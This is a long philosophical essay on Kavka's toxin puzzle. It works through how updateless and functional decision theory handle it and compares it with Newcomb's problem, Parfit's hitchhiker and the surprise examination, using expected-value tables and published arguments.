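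Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of impossible suppositions FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, but they consider the problem technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. A follower of FDT only needs to work out how a particular prediction would change. In the toxin puzzle, that means asking what you would have foreseen at midnight if your reasoning about the vial had led to the other answer. Most people could answer that confidently without a theory of impossible suppositions, but FDT still needs one.

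Demski concedes more in his reply. He thinks that logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted, largely deals with the worry about incoherent probabilities. But we cannot use it to work out what would be true if a function had a different output. Demski would regard this gap as damning if any rival theory could avoid it, but he thinks CDT has the same problem, because if physics is ultimately mathematics, asking what would happen if you acted differently also means supposing a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz disagrees. He says that a causal theorist who considers taking one box imagines a perfectly possible situation in which her decision function outputs one-boxing.

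Schwarz also asks why FDT needs the impossible supposition. You could suppose instead that you are the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in this situation. Agents who choose the act and agents who don't are both possible, so this supposition involves no contradiction. It fits the toxin puzzle well. If you are the kind of person who drinks on finding the money, and were already that kind of person last night, the scanner has very probably found the intention. The figures of $980,100 and $10,000 stay the same, and you can use ordinary psychology to work out what such a person's mental state would be at midnight.

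The drawback is that the theory is now about dispositions, and closer to the proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier that Schwarz says FDT resembles. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar change, asking what would happen if you used a different decision function. They reject it because the predictor has modelled your actual function, so you would still have to imagine that function behaving differently. The problem is milder with a scanner that reads only you, since if you were a different person it would have read a different brain.

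For the toxin puzzle, the most important of Schwarz's questions is what to hold fixed. If we imagine FDT's output for one decision problem changing, does its output for a different problem stay the same? If it doesn't, Schwarz warns, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. In the toxin puzzle, you decide what to intend at midnight and whether to drink when you face the vial. If we keep your midnight conclusion fixed while we vary F, the scanner detects the same intention either way, and you should not drink. The argument for drinking works only if the midnight conclusion varies with F. We have a reason to let it vary, because the midnight calculation uses F as an input, but only if you actually form your intentions by working out what you will do.

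A similar problem arises if the scanner requires an unconditional intention to drink, whether or not the money arrives. F covers only the case in which you find the money, and your decision function has a separate output for when you don't. Assume again that the midnight state tracks these outputs perfectly. If you are sure that you would drink without the money, setting F to "drink" is worth $980,000 and setting it to "don't drink" is worth $100. If you are sure that you wouldn't, the scanner will find no unconditional intention for either value of F, so drinking is worth $9,900 and not drinking is worth $10,000. The formula therefore recommends drinking to someone who expects to drink in both cases, and not drinking to someone who expects to refuse in both.

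Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses a whole policy that specifies an act for every observation. They use the simpler formula because, as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents. The strict scanner looks like an exception, unless the billionaire counts as a second agent. Always drinking is worth $980,000 and never drinking is worth $10,000, so an agent who compares complete policies will choose to drink, whatever she expected of herself beforehand.

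## Applying updateless decision theory

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), you rank complete policies by the beliefs you held before you observed anything, pick the best one, and do what it prescribes for the situation you are in. When Kavka's agent finds the million in his account, he learns which part of his policy applies, but he still ranks the policies the same way.

### From one output to a whole policy

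Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes the first, narrower version of the theory, a decision algorithm that takes all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. For each possible output, the algorithm works out what would follow in every world it cares about, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. The worlds keep the weights they had before the input arrived. If a world never presents this input, and nothing in it depends on the output, it adds the same amount to the value of every option, so the algorithm can leave it out of the calculation without setting its probability to zero.

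Dai published a revised version in 2010 that chooses the whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write the two versions as formulas. In simplified notation, with E for expected value by your prior beliefs and U for utility, they are:

UDT 1.0: on observing *o*, do the act *a* that maximizes E[U | my policy prescribes *a* for *o*]

UDT 1.1: follow the policy π that maximizes E[U | my policy is π]

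Evidential decision theory (EDT) maximizes E[U | I have observed *o* and I do *a*]. UDT 1.0 drops the observation from the condition, and UDT 1.1 also replaces the single act with a policy.

Demski and his co-authors explain the need for the second change with a memory experiment. You press a red or a green button, the experimenter erases your memory of the choice, tells you that this is your second turn, and asks you to choose again. You get $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If you follow UDT 1.0 and think there is more than a two-in-three chance that you press red on the other turn, you will press red on this one. If you follow UDT 1.1, you compare the four combinations of presses and pick green twice.

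An updateless agent can still respond to what she observes. In another of Dai's examples, you draw balls from an urn that starts with five red and five white ones. Before each draw you state the probability of red, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy. The best policy, judged before the first draw, is to state the proportion of red balls remaining, so after drawing one red ball you should say 4/9. Someone who updated her beliefs in the ordinary way would say the same. The two approaches differ only when what you would do after one observation affects your outcome after another, or affects which observation you make.

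UDT also differs from functional decision theory (FDT) in how it connects a policy with the world. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, Dai preferred to treat the choice as evidence, as EDT does, whereas FDT uses a dependency graph. If the scanner detects only recklessness, and reckless people tend to adopt policies of drinking, FDT recommends not drinking, while a version of UDT that conditions on the policy could recommend drinking. The figures below assume that your state at midnight exactly matches your policy, so the two theories agree about the chance of payment.

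### The four policies

Kavka's agent sees whether he has the money and then drinks or doesn't, so he has four possible policies. Their values depend on which intention the scanner requires. A lenient scanner requires only that he intend to drink if he finds the money, while a strict one requires that he intend to drink whether or not he finds it.

| Policy | Lenient scanner | Strict scanner |
|---|---|---|
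| Always drink | 0.99 × $990,000 − 0.01 × $10,000 = $980,000 | $980,000 |
| Never drink | 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Drink only if paid | 0.99 × $990,000 = $980,100 | 0.01 × $990,000 = $9,900 |
| Drink only if unpaid | 0.01 × $1,000,000 − 0.99 × $10,000 = $100 | $100 |

With the lenient scanner, the best policy is to drink only if you find the money. It beats always drinking by $100, because you avoid the illness in the 1 per cent of cases where the scanner misses your intention. With the strict scanner, planning not to drink if the money is missing disqualifies you, so always drinking is best by a wide margin. UDT therefore recommends drinking with either scanner once the million is in your account. If the money isn't there, it recommends drinking only with the strict scanner.

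A scanner that forecasts the act itself complicates the lenient case, because either forecast comes true for someone who drinks only if paid. If the scanner is never wrong, that policy is worth $990,000 when the scanner forecasts drinking and nothing when it doesn't, and the set-up doesn't determine which forecast it will make. Always drinking is worth $990,000 for certain. An updateless agent should therefore choose to drink whether or not she is paid, unless she is sure the scanner would forecast drinking under the policy of drinking only if paid.

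With the strict scanner, someone who follows UDT 1.0 can end up refusing in both cases, as can someone who applies the simple formula for FDT. If she is sure that she would refuse without the money, she refuses with it too. But she needs only about a 1 in 9,800 chance that she would drink without the money for drinking with it to be the better output. Drinking without the money is better if there is more than about a 1 per cent chance that she would drink with it. Both figures assume that she treats her two outputs as independent. A follower of UDT 1.1 does not need to estimate how she would act in the other case.

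Demski and his co-authors also give a way to tell when an updateless agent will act as if she had updated. Her expected utility is a sum over the observations she might make:

E[U | policy] = Σ P(*o* | policy) × E[U | policy and *o*]

An agent can choose what to do after one observation by looking only at that observation's term in the expected-utility sum, provided her choice doesn't change the probability of any observation or her expected utility after the others. She can't do this in the toxin puzzle, because being disposed to drink the toxin after finding the money raises the probability of finding it from 0.01 to 0.99.

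You can be paid without drinking if the scanner responds to a passing feeling of resolve that you can produce whatever your policy is. In that case UDT recommends leaving the toxin alone, as all the other theories do. It recommends drinking only when payment depends on your policy, so denying that dependence is not an objection to how UDT chooses.

### Drinking after the prize is gone

In the original puzzle, the person who drinks is at least the person who got the million. Pittard's coin version, in which Verity meets the toxin only on heads and can win only on tails, removes this consolation. Before a single toss, the policy of drinking on heads is worth

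0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $10,000 = $495,000

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After heads, drinking costs $10,000 and refusing costs nothing. Pittard thinks that, with only one toss, Verity has no reason to drink. UDT tells her to drink, because the observation that the coin landed heads doesn't change the ranking of the two policies.

In the sum above, her choice after heads changes what she can expect after tails, while the chance of heads stays at one half. An agent who updates first has already dropped the tails term when she chooses, so she has only the illness left to consider.

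Dai's first worked example, known as counterfactual mugging, has the same structure. You start with $100, and a predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor asks you for the $100. On tails, it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. If the predictor is reliable, paying leaves you with $5,050 on average, and refusing leaves you with $100.

The LessWrong entry points out that causal decision theory (CDT) and EDT turn against paying at different times. The same analysis applies to Verity if the billionaire finds out what she would do by examining her the day before the toss. Here is whether each theory would have her commit herself to drinking, or drink if the time has come:

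| When Verity chooses | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the examination | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| After the examination, before the toss | No | Yes | Yes |
| After heads | No | No | Yes |

Once the examination is over, a commitment cannot affect its result, so under CDT only the commitment's downside matters. Under EDT, the commitment is still favorable evidence about what the billionaire found, at least if Verity regards the two as correlated. After the coin lands heads, there is no prize left, so her choice cannot be evidence about whether she will win one.

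Choosing by policy also changes the result in the repeated game. Pittard's solution fails for a toss that Verity knows is the last, and for the single, more unpleasant red toxin. An updateless agent would still drink in both cases. Beforehand, the policy of drinking is worth $495,000 on the last toss, and $490,000 with the red toxin if that toxin is twice as bad for her. Pittard's theological application relies on later cases, so it has to deny that God ever knows that a choice is the last one involving serious responsibility. An updateless reason would make that denial unnecessary, but only for someone who accepts that it is a reason.

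David Gauthier also defends drinking by considering more than the single act, but on Levy's account of his argument, you should abandon a plan if carrying it out leaves you worse off than if you had never adopted it. By this test, Kavka's agent should drink once he has the million, because he is still better off than if he had never adopted the plan. Verity should not drink after heads, because doing so would leave her worse off. Under UDT, both should drink.

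### Good policies and rational acts

Many philosophers would accept every figure in the four-policy table and still say that you should not drink. The table ranks policies by the value of having them, and it doesn't follow that each act a good policy prescribes is rational when the time comes. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay on the philosophy blog Bentham's Bulldog, makes this objection to FDT, and the objection applies equally to UDT. The essay argues that a decision theory should tell you which choice is wise when you make it, and that which dispositions are useful to have is a separate question.

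One of its examples is close to the toxin puzzle. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9 per cent of the time predicts whether you would painfully cut off your leg thirty years after waking, for no benefit, and wakes you only if the prediction is that you would. Being woken is very good for you. According to the essay, it would be absurd to cut off your leg when the thirty years are up, because doing so cannot change the fact that you were woken. Kavka's agent can say much the same about the million, which is already in his account with probability 1, so drinking the toxin cannot make it any more certain.

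The example is forceful partly because the agent loses a leg. If waking instead meant a day's illness thirty years later, going through with it would look odd but hardly mad. The structure would be the same, so someone who finds the milder act merely eccentric may be objecting to the loss of a leg rather than to acting on a policy. But reducing the harm doesn't settle whether the act is rational. If it is a mistake to accept a harm because of a benefit already received, then drinking the toxin is also a mistake, though a less harmful one.

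MacAskill's Bomb case, which the essay repeats, is more extreme. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will burn you to death if you take it. A predictor put the bomb there because she expected you to choose the right-hand box, and she makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. The policy of always taking the left-hand box is worth having in advance, since it saves $100 at almost no risk, but if you follow it now that the bomb is in the box, you will die to save $100.

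An agent who finds the million and drinks differs from the agent in Bomb, because he is one of the 99 per cent for whom the policy worked. A closer match is someone who faces the strict scanner, adopts the policy of always drinking, and wakes up to find no money. Under UDT, she should still drink. This happens to 1 in 100 people with her policy, and each of them gets ill without getting the million. Anyone who thinks Bomb refutes UDT should think the same of this case, while a defender can say that a 99 per cent chance of the million was worth an expected cost of $100.

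Defenders of FDT sometimes reply to such cases that you can't tell whether you are the real person or the predictor's simulation, and that if you are the simulation, your choice still affects what the real person gets. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* answers that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and that a self-interested simulation wouldn't care about the real person's money. The defenders' reply doesn't help Kavka's agent either, because the scanner reads a brain at midnight and needn't simulate anyone looking at a bank balance the next day.

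A more promising defence considers how people come to face the vial with a million dollars. Suppose 10,000 people drink only if paid, another 10,000 never drink, and all of them face the lenient scanner. The money goes to 9,900 of the first group and 100 of the second. Among those paid, the refusers end up $10,000 better off than the drinkers. Across everyone who received the offer, the drinkers average $980,100 and the refusers $10,000. Defenders of updateless choice think the second comparison is the right test of a decision theory, because a theory's advice helps determine which situations its followers get into. Judging refusal only by its results at the vial leaves out the 9,900 refusers who never received the million.

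This is a good reason not to judge a theory only by its best results, but the objector can accept it. The essay argues that in any situation that directly rewards irrational choices, the people who make them will end up richer. It adds that each theory does best by its own standard, so counting winnings cannot settle which standard is correct. The lucky refuser who has the money is certain which group he belongs to, and he can no longer win or lose the average amount for everyone else.

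Another defence is that a person's decisions should work together. Under CDT, at midnight you should become someone who will drink, but the next afternoon you should not drink, so the theory seems to set you against yourself. In the toxin puzzle, though, your midnight and afternoon selves largely agree. Even at midnight you would most like to be paid and then not drink. You want to be a drinker only because the scanner makes that outcome almost impossible to get. Refusing in the afternoon breaks the midnight plan, but once the money has come, it doesn't frustrate any goal you had at midnight.

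The toxin puzzle makes the objector's position harder to maintain than the leg or the bomb does. He thinks it is rational to have the disposition but irrational to act on it. If Kavka is right about intentions, a clear-headed person who believes that acting on the disposition is irrational cannot have it, at least without the outside help that the contract forbids. The objector therefore has to accept that rational people don't get the million. That doesn't prove that drinking is rational. As Levy notes, we can argue that drinking is rational and so it is possible to intend to drink, or that drinking is irrational and so it is impossible to intend to. Someone who argues the first way can use UDT as a worked-out theory of why drinking is rational, but she still needs to defend its central assumption, that a rational act is whatever the best policy prescribes.

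### Keeping the same rule overnight

One argument for that assumption is that a rational agent should approve of her own way of deciding. Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts her later self if she would not prefer to modify that self, given the chance. They regard a theory as in some sense inconsistent if it tells its followers to switch to a different one. CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem. Both CDT and EDT fail it in the toxin puzzle, because followers of either would pay up to $970,000 at midnight to bind themselves to drink.

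Followers of UDT 1.1 would pay nothing to modify themselves. Demski and colleagues prove more generally that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers self-modification if an agent's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour, an assumption they call policy fairness. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it, so under policy fairness the two are equally good.

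Kavka's offer isn't strictly fair in this sense. Someone who has a hypnotist implant the intention may behave the same way the next afternoon as someone who simply decides to drink, but the billionaire pays only the one who decides. The conclusion still holds because this unfairness counts against modifying yourself. It would fail if the billionaire paid only people who had visited a hypnotist, since followers of UDT would then want to visit one. The argument therefore needs some assumption about fairness.

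Demski and colleagues find their own theorem unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 settles the whole policy in one calculation, so the later self has no real decision to make and there is little to trust. Kavka's agent, by contrast, can reconsider when the vial is in front of him. UDT 1.0 is more realistic in this respect because it chooses its response to each observation separately. But the corresponding theorem must assume that these choices don't get stuck in a combination that is worse than another available one.

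Whether that assumption holds in the toxin puzzle depends on the scanner. With the lenient scanner, drinking is better if you find the money and not drinking is better if you don't, whatever you would do in the other case. With the strict scanner, someone who is sure she would refuse in both cases is stuck at $10,000, even though always drinking would give her $980,000, so she would have a reason to become a follower of UDT 1.1.

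A third theorem replaces this assumption with several others about how the agent reasons about herself. She must know that she will follow UDT 1.0, but she needn't know what she will do later. She must also estimate the value of her future choice at least as highly as she would if she already knew what it would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. This requirement is demanding in general, but not in the toxin puzzle, where the agent has only two acts to consider and can work out their values the night before.

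These results show that an agent who uses UDT can approve of it, but they don't oblige anyone else to adopt self-approval as a test. The later decision passes because the agent judges it by the same prior beliefs she used to select it. A causal theorist can reply that it is reasonable to want to be a different kind of agent when someone is paying you to be one. Still, the test seems more reasonable here than in many cases, because the agent learns nothing surprising overnight. By the afternoon she has learned that the money arrived, as she expected, and that she can no longer affect it, as she always knew would happen. If her way of deciding leads her to reverse her plan because of this, she has some reason to be dissatisfied with it.

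### Which information to ignore

An updateless agent needs a set of prior beliefs, and the theory doesn't specify how far back to go for them. The four-policy table uses your beliefs from just after you hear the offer. If you instead used your beliefs from before you had heard of any offers, you would have to consider the billionaire suggested by Schwarz's work, who rewards people who would refuse Kavka's toxin.

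Let *k* be your early probability of receiving Kavka's offer and *v* that of meeting this other billionaire. Assume that he also pays a million, is also right 99 per cent of the time, and asks nobody to drink anything. Being someone who drinks on finding Kavka's money gains $970,100 if you get Kavka's offer and loses $980,000 if you meet the other billionaire. Drinking is the better policy only if

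*k* × $970,100 > *v* × $980,000

so *k* has to be slightly larger than *v*. If you once thought the two offers equally likely, UDT with those early beliefs tells you to refuse the toxin, even though only Kavka's billionaire ever turned up. Most people would want to use the fact that he did. But once we allow the agent to update on the offer, we need a reason not to let her update on the money as well.

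Demski and colleagues suggest where such a reason might come from. They imagine a counterfactual mugging with a $10 payment and a $100 reward, in which the coin may be biased and the predictor first shows you some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what you would do after seeing those tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If it averages over everything you might have seen, you should ignore the tosses and pay. Under UDT 1.1, you therefore use a piece of information exactly when the predictor takes it into account.

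The two toxin scanners fit this pattern. The lenient one checks what you would do given that the money is in your account, so your decision to drink may depend on the balance. The strict one checks whether you intend to drink regardless of the balance, so your decision can't depend on it.

The same reasoning applies to other news. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that you will learn in the morning that the toxin comes from a bad batch and would do harm you would pay $5 million to avoid. If the scanner detects ordinary intentions, you could presumably make an exception for this and still be paid, just as someone who intends to go to work doesn't intend to go if the house is on fire. Making the exception is then worth 0.99 × 0.001 × $5,000,000 = $4,950 in advance. But if the scanner pays only for an intention without exceptions, always drinking is still worth about $975,000, so UDT recommends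 drinking even from the bad batch.

A policy can account for foreseeable news more easily than for new ideas. A person with limited time to think may have poor beliefs at midnight because she hasn't finished thinking. Demski and colleagues regard this as a serious problem for UDT, since what you would have committed to before thinking properly may be close to arbitrary. She could try to learn everything she can and then act only on what is useful, but deciding what is useful after she has learned it lets the information influence her choice, and that influence may be exactly what makes her fail the scan. If she decides beforehand, she may exclude something she needed to know.

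For example, suppose that someone plans at midnight to drink, and does not think of Kavka's argument against drinking until the next afternoon. If she would abandon the plan on hearing a good enough argument, and the scanner can detect this, she may not get the million dollars. If she resolves to ignore all such arguments, she is more likely to get the money, but she will also ignore an argument that shows she has misread the contract and that the toxin is far more dangerous than she thought.

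## Comparing the puzzle with Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker

Once you have the million, functional and updateless decision theory (FDT and UDT) can recommend drinking the toxin, while causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT) don't. They divide the same way over Parfit's hitchhiker, a much better-known case. If the two cases have the same structure, we could learn as much from the hitchhiker as from the toxin puzzle, without having to say what an intention is.

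### A ride out of the desert

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He offers the only other driver, a stranger, a great reward to take him home, but he can't pay her until they arrive. He can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also knows he never does what he believes will be worse for him, as paying after the ride would be. So he knows he would break his promise, the driver can tell, and he spends the night in the desert.

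Later versions raise the stakes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the traveller is dying, and death would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city and can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. If we count rescue as a gain of $1,000,000, a traveller who would pay can expect 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and one who wouldn't can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Even if the driver were right only 51 per cent of the time, a traveller who would pay could expect $509,490, and one who wouldn't could expect $490,000. But once the traveller is in the city, CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the $1,000. Their followers foresee this in the desert, so they can't honestly say they will pay.

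Yudkowsky, in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, makes the driver an expert on facial expressions. What you would do in the city determines both whether you pay and whether you believe in the desert that you will pay. You can't keep that belief from showing on your face. The driver may also ask whether you are trying to think one thing now while knowing you will probably think another in the city. That question would catch anyone who planned to intend to drink the toxin and then change her mind.

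Parfit considers the objection that the traveller could simply decide to keep his promise, because making that decision would get him home. Parfit replies that the traveller cannot decide to do what he knows he won't do. Kavka had argued much the same about intentions a year earlier. Parfit doesn't conclude that paying would be rational. He is examining a theory on which it is irrational to do what you believe will be worse for you. On that theory, the traveller should become trustworthy if he can, but keeping the promise would still be irrational.

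To show that these judgements are compatible, Parfit imagines that a robber threatens to shoot his children unless he opens his safe. Parfit takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug even though he then acts irrationally. The example is meant to refute the principle that if it was rational to acquire a motive and would be irrational to lose it, acting on it can't be irrational. Even if that principle were true, it wouldn't justify drinking the toxin, because once the million has arrived, losing the motive to drink would save you c and so wouldn't be irrational. A defender of drinking needs a stronger principle, such as UDT's rule of ranking policies by your earlier beliefs.

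### Four cases side by side

| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Hitchhiker | Toxin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the other party detects | What you will choose | What you would choose on seeing both boxes full | Whether you honestly expect to pay | Whether you intend to drink |
| Do you know the result before you act? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can you prepare? | Usually no warning | Usually no warning | Briefly, by any means available | For several hours, without outside help |
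| CDT | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Don't pay | Don't drink |
| EDT | Take one box | Take both boxes | Don't pay | Don't drink |
| FDT and UDT | Take one box | Take one box | Pay | Drink, if the intention depends on your policy |

The table gives the usual verdict that EDT takes both boxes when both are transparent, but this is open to dispute. In the formal model of *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023), EDT still recommends one box in this case. That result requires a further assumption, such as a predictor who is never wrong, in which case EDT assigns no value to taking both boxes after seeing that they are full.

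In the toxin puzzle, Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent Newcomb problem, you know the result before you act, and each theory's recommendation follows the same pattern in all three. The toxin puzzle therefore distinguishes between these theories no better than the other two do. If it tests anything new, the difference must lie in what the scanner detects or in how you are allowed to prepare.

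### Whether the cases are isomorphic

Two decision problems are isomorphic if we can pair off their options, circumstances and results so that everything relevant to the choice matches. David Lewis paired off Newcomb's problem in this way with a prisoner's dilemma played against a psychological twin who reasons exactly as you do. In the dilemma, you get $1,000,000 if your twin cooperates and another $1,000 if you defect, so your twin's choice takes the place of the opaque box.

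A commenter on LessWrong has called the toxin puzzle isomorphic to Parfit's hitchhiker, except that the billionaire's motives are alien. There are good reasons for this comparison. In another wiki entry, *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, Academian and Heighn define the hitchhiker problem as one in which the agent must make a sacrifice later to get a benefit earlier, and the toxin puzzle fits this definition. The billionaire's odd motives don't affect the expected payoffs, which also match if we raise the driver's fare to $10,000. A traveller who would pay can then expect $980,100 and one who wouldn't can expect $10,000, exactly as with the lenient scanner.

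The toxin puzzle resembles Parfit's hitchhiker less closely when the benefit doesn't arrive. A traveller whom the driver leaves behind has no further choice to make, but someone who finds no money in her account can still drink the toxin. This matters if the scanner requires her to intend to drink whether or not the money is there. The hitchhiker problem has no equivalent requirement, since a driver is unlikely to ask for payment for a ride he didn't give. Yudkowsky and Soares call the hitchhiker "precisely equivalent" to the transparent Newcomb problem, although a player who sees that the large-prize box is empty can also still choose whether to take the $1,000. This extra choice doesn't undermine the equivalence because their predictor considers only what you would do on seeing both boxes full.

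Another difference is that the driver wants the traveller to pay, while the billionaire wants only an intention to drink the toxin. A traveller with a chip in her brain that forces her to pay can honestly say that she will, and the driver will be glad to take her, but a chip that forced someone to drink wouldn't earn the million. The traveller could also hire a hitman to punish her for not paying, whereas Kavka's contract forbids such arrangements. Conversely, a traveller who sincerely means to pay but doubts her willpower may be unable to promise that she will. The driver might leave her in the desert, while a scanner looking for the corresponding intention might well find it.

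Parfit's hitchhiker has the same gap between the earlier state of mind and the later act as the toxin puzzle, but it is easy to miss if we assume that the traveller can foresee her own decision. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce a driver who detects lies, then describe the driver as predicting whether you will pay. These abilities are equivalent only if honest travellers know what they will do. A traveller who honestly expects to pay but changes her mind in the city would get past a lie detector, but not a perfect predictor.

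People may react differently to problems with the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares ask why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. They suggest that the prospect of dying in the desert is more vivid, or that refusing to pay feels like betraying someone who saved your life. In the toxin puzzle, nobody gains if you drink the toxin, and you have promised the billionaire nothing. Someone who would pay the driver but refuse the toxin may therefore be responding to a debt, so her verdict on the hitchhiker would be weak support for FDT. The transparent Newcomb problem also involves no debt, but it only requires you to leave $1,000 behind, which many people will find easier than making themselves ill.

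### The surprise examination

Goldstein and Cave make a broader claim that also covers the surprise examination. A teacher announces a surprise exam for one day next week. A pupil reasons that it can't be on Friday, because by Thursday evening he would expect it. Thursday is then the last possible day, so he rules it out the same way, and so on back to Monday. The exam then takes place and surprises him.

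In Goldstein and Cave's version of the surprise exam, the pupil enjoys surprises, so his jackpot is an exam that he is justified in not expecting. But he trusts his teacher, so he has reason to expect the exam that is supposed to surprise him. In the toxin puzzle, the jackpot is the million without the illness, and anyone who intends to win it intends both to drink and not to drink. Similarly, a Newcomb player who wants the jackpot has to want to take one box while wanting to take both. In each case, the reasoning goes back and forth without reaching a conclusion.

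This explains well why the puzzles feel alike, but sharing this structure isn't enough to make two decision problems equivalent. Goldstein and Cave find the same structure in Moore's paradox, the oddity of asserting something and adding that you don't believe it, which involves no choice between payoffs. They also acknowledge that the surprise examination involves reasoning backwards from a last day, which the other puzzles don't. For the toxin puzzle to match it, the billionaire would have to renew his offer for four more days, each time on condition that you had formed the previous intention.

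Goldstein and Cave focus on winning the jackpot rather than maximizing expected value. They agree that a Newcomb player who wants the most money on average should take one box, but for the jackpot they recommend tossing a coin and letting it decide. The predictor can then only guess, so the player has a one in four chance of the jackpot, compared with roughly one in 200 otherwise. With their amounts, the coin-tosser averages $505,000, while a committed one-boxer averages $990,000 against a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time.

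The coin doesn't work for the toxin, because someone who will drink only if the coin lands heads doesn't have an unqualified intention to drink. Goldstein and Cave instead suggest using it to choose where to drink. You might end up in a dark, crowded nightclub, where someone could knock the vial out of your hand. A player can defeat a predictor by acting randomly, but the scanner doesn't need to predict the act. Goldstein and Cave regard this difference between the puzzles as insignificant, yet it is why they need a different remedy for the toxin.

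### Paying for the intention itself

The best reason to think the toxin puzzle adds something to the other two problems is that the billionaire pays for an intention. Newcomb's predictor could base its prediction on your home town, and Parfit's driver mainly wants her fare. In Kavka's puzzle nothing can substitute for the intention, so we have to ask whether you can form an intention because having it will benefit you, when carrying it out will not.

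In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, Burgess sees a similarity between the toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem because in both you can have a reason to intend something without having a reason to do it. That seems right if the predictor relies on your intentions and you hear about the game early enough to form one. But Newcomb's problem requires neither condition, while the toxin puzzle does require an intention.

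In *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, van Hees and Roy (2007) show why intentions of this kind are hard to represent. They start from an ordinary decision tree, in which each branch is an act or a chance event. A plan of action specifies what to do at every point you could reach by following it. They consider ideal agents, who know the whole tree and never miscalculate. For such agents, an intention is usually just a plan of action, and is mainly useful for choosing among equally good plans.

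The difficulty comes from what van Hees and Roy call autonomous consequences, which an intention has apart from the act it leads to. They borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman about two bombers whose attacks both kill children in a school. One bomber wants to kill the children to spread terror. The other is attacking a munitions plant next door and would still bomb it if the school were empty. Only the first bomber may face prosecution for intending the deaths. An ordinary tree that records only whether each man drops his bombs can't represent this difference. Van Hees and Roy therefore make the payoff depend on the agent's whole plan, including what he would have done if the children had been somewhere else.

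They don't think this is enough for the toxin puzzle, because it describes an agent who already has his intentions, whereas Kavka's agent has to form one. So they add a move to the tree. The agent first chooses whether to form the intention to drink, and if he forms it, he later chooses whether to drink. They then require a rational agent to intend only a plan with the highest expected payoff. They also add a consistency requirement that anyone who plans to form an intention must also plan to carry it out.

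The most profitable plan, forming the intention and not drinking, is inconsistent. Forming the intention and drinking is consistent but pays less. Van Hees and Roy conclude that standard decision theory cannot account for this kind of effect. They also prove that whenever forming an intention is a separate move, rewarding only those who form the intention and then do something else produces the same conflict between profit and consistency.

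The proof shows that the two requirements can conflict, but not which one should take priority. If you apply consistency first, it rules out intending to drink and then not drinking. The best remaining plan is to intend to drink and then drink, which is worth $990,000 with a perfect scanner. If you start with the afternoon's choice, as Kavka does, not drinking is better by c, so consistency rules out the intention to drink and you get nothing. Followers of UDT and CDT can both accept the tree and still disagree about the order in which to apply the requirements.

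Van Hees and Roy regard the puzzle as more than a curiosity because the same effects matter when people return favours. They describe it as a one-person reciprocation problem. This description fits the comparison with the hitchhiker well, because the traveller has to be ready to repay someone else, while Kavka's agent has only his own earlier intention to honour.

### The intention as a sign of the policy

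Someone who judges policies can reply that you don't need to choose the intention for its own effects. You choose a policy for what to do when you find the money, and your brain at midnight reflects that policy. The intention is the part of the policy that the scanner can read, just as an honest face is the part of the traveller's policy that the driver can read.

Van Hees and Roy's treatment of the bombers supports this reply. If the payoff can depend on your whole plan, we can drop the separate move of forming an intention from the decision tree, leaving only the choice of whether to drink. With a perfect scanner, the plan to drink is worth $990,000 and the plan not to drink is worth nothing. The profitable but inconsistent plan, to intend to drink and then not drink, doesn't appear in this tree because anyone whose plan is to drink will drink.

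UDT evaluates policies and CDT evaluates acts, but *Coherent Care* denies that this difference reconciles updateless theories with their rivals. In the toxin puzzle, at least, the distinction is of little use to the agent. She can accept both rankings, but she still has to either drink or not, and if she expects to follow CDT at the vial, she can't form the intention to drink.

Defending the policy view by pointing to how rich its followers become is also risky. In *The Newxin puzzle*, Andreou (2008) constructs a further choice problem to examine theories that tie rationality more closely to practical success. She argues that this approach requires a more radical revision of practical rationality than its supporters have recognized.

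People who intend to drink and then change their minds are a more immediate problem for the reply. In the earlier example of 20,000 people, 1,000 of those who intended to drink didn't, and 990 of them got the money. The scanner read these 990 people correctly, because they intended to drink at midnight. But they didn't drink after finding the money, so in UDT's terms their policy was not to drink, and their intention was misleading evidence of their policy.

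A policy theorist can treat these cases as errors. The chance of payment for someone who doesn't drink is then about 0.10 instead of 0.01, and drinkers still have a large advantage if the difference reflects real dependence on their policies. But this doesn't explain how a person can sincerely intend one thing while having the opposite policy. Alternatively, the theorist can say that these people had one policy at midnight and another in the afternoon. That is closer to how we normally describe a change of mind, but under UDT an agent chooses a single policy for both times, and the theory doesn't explain how a person moves from one policy to another.

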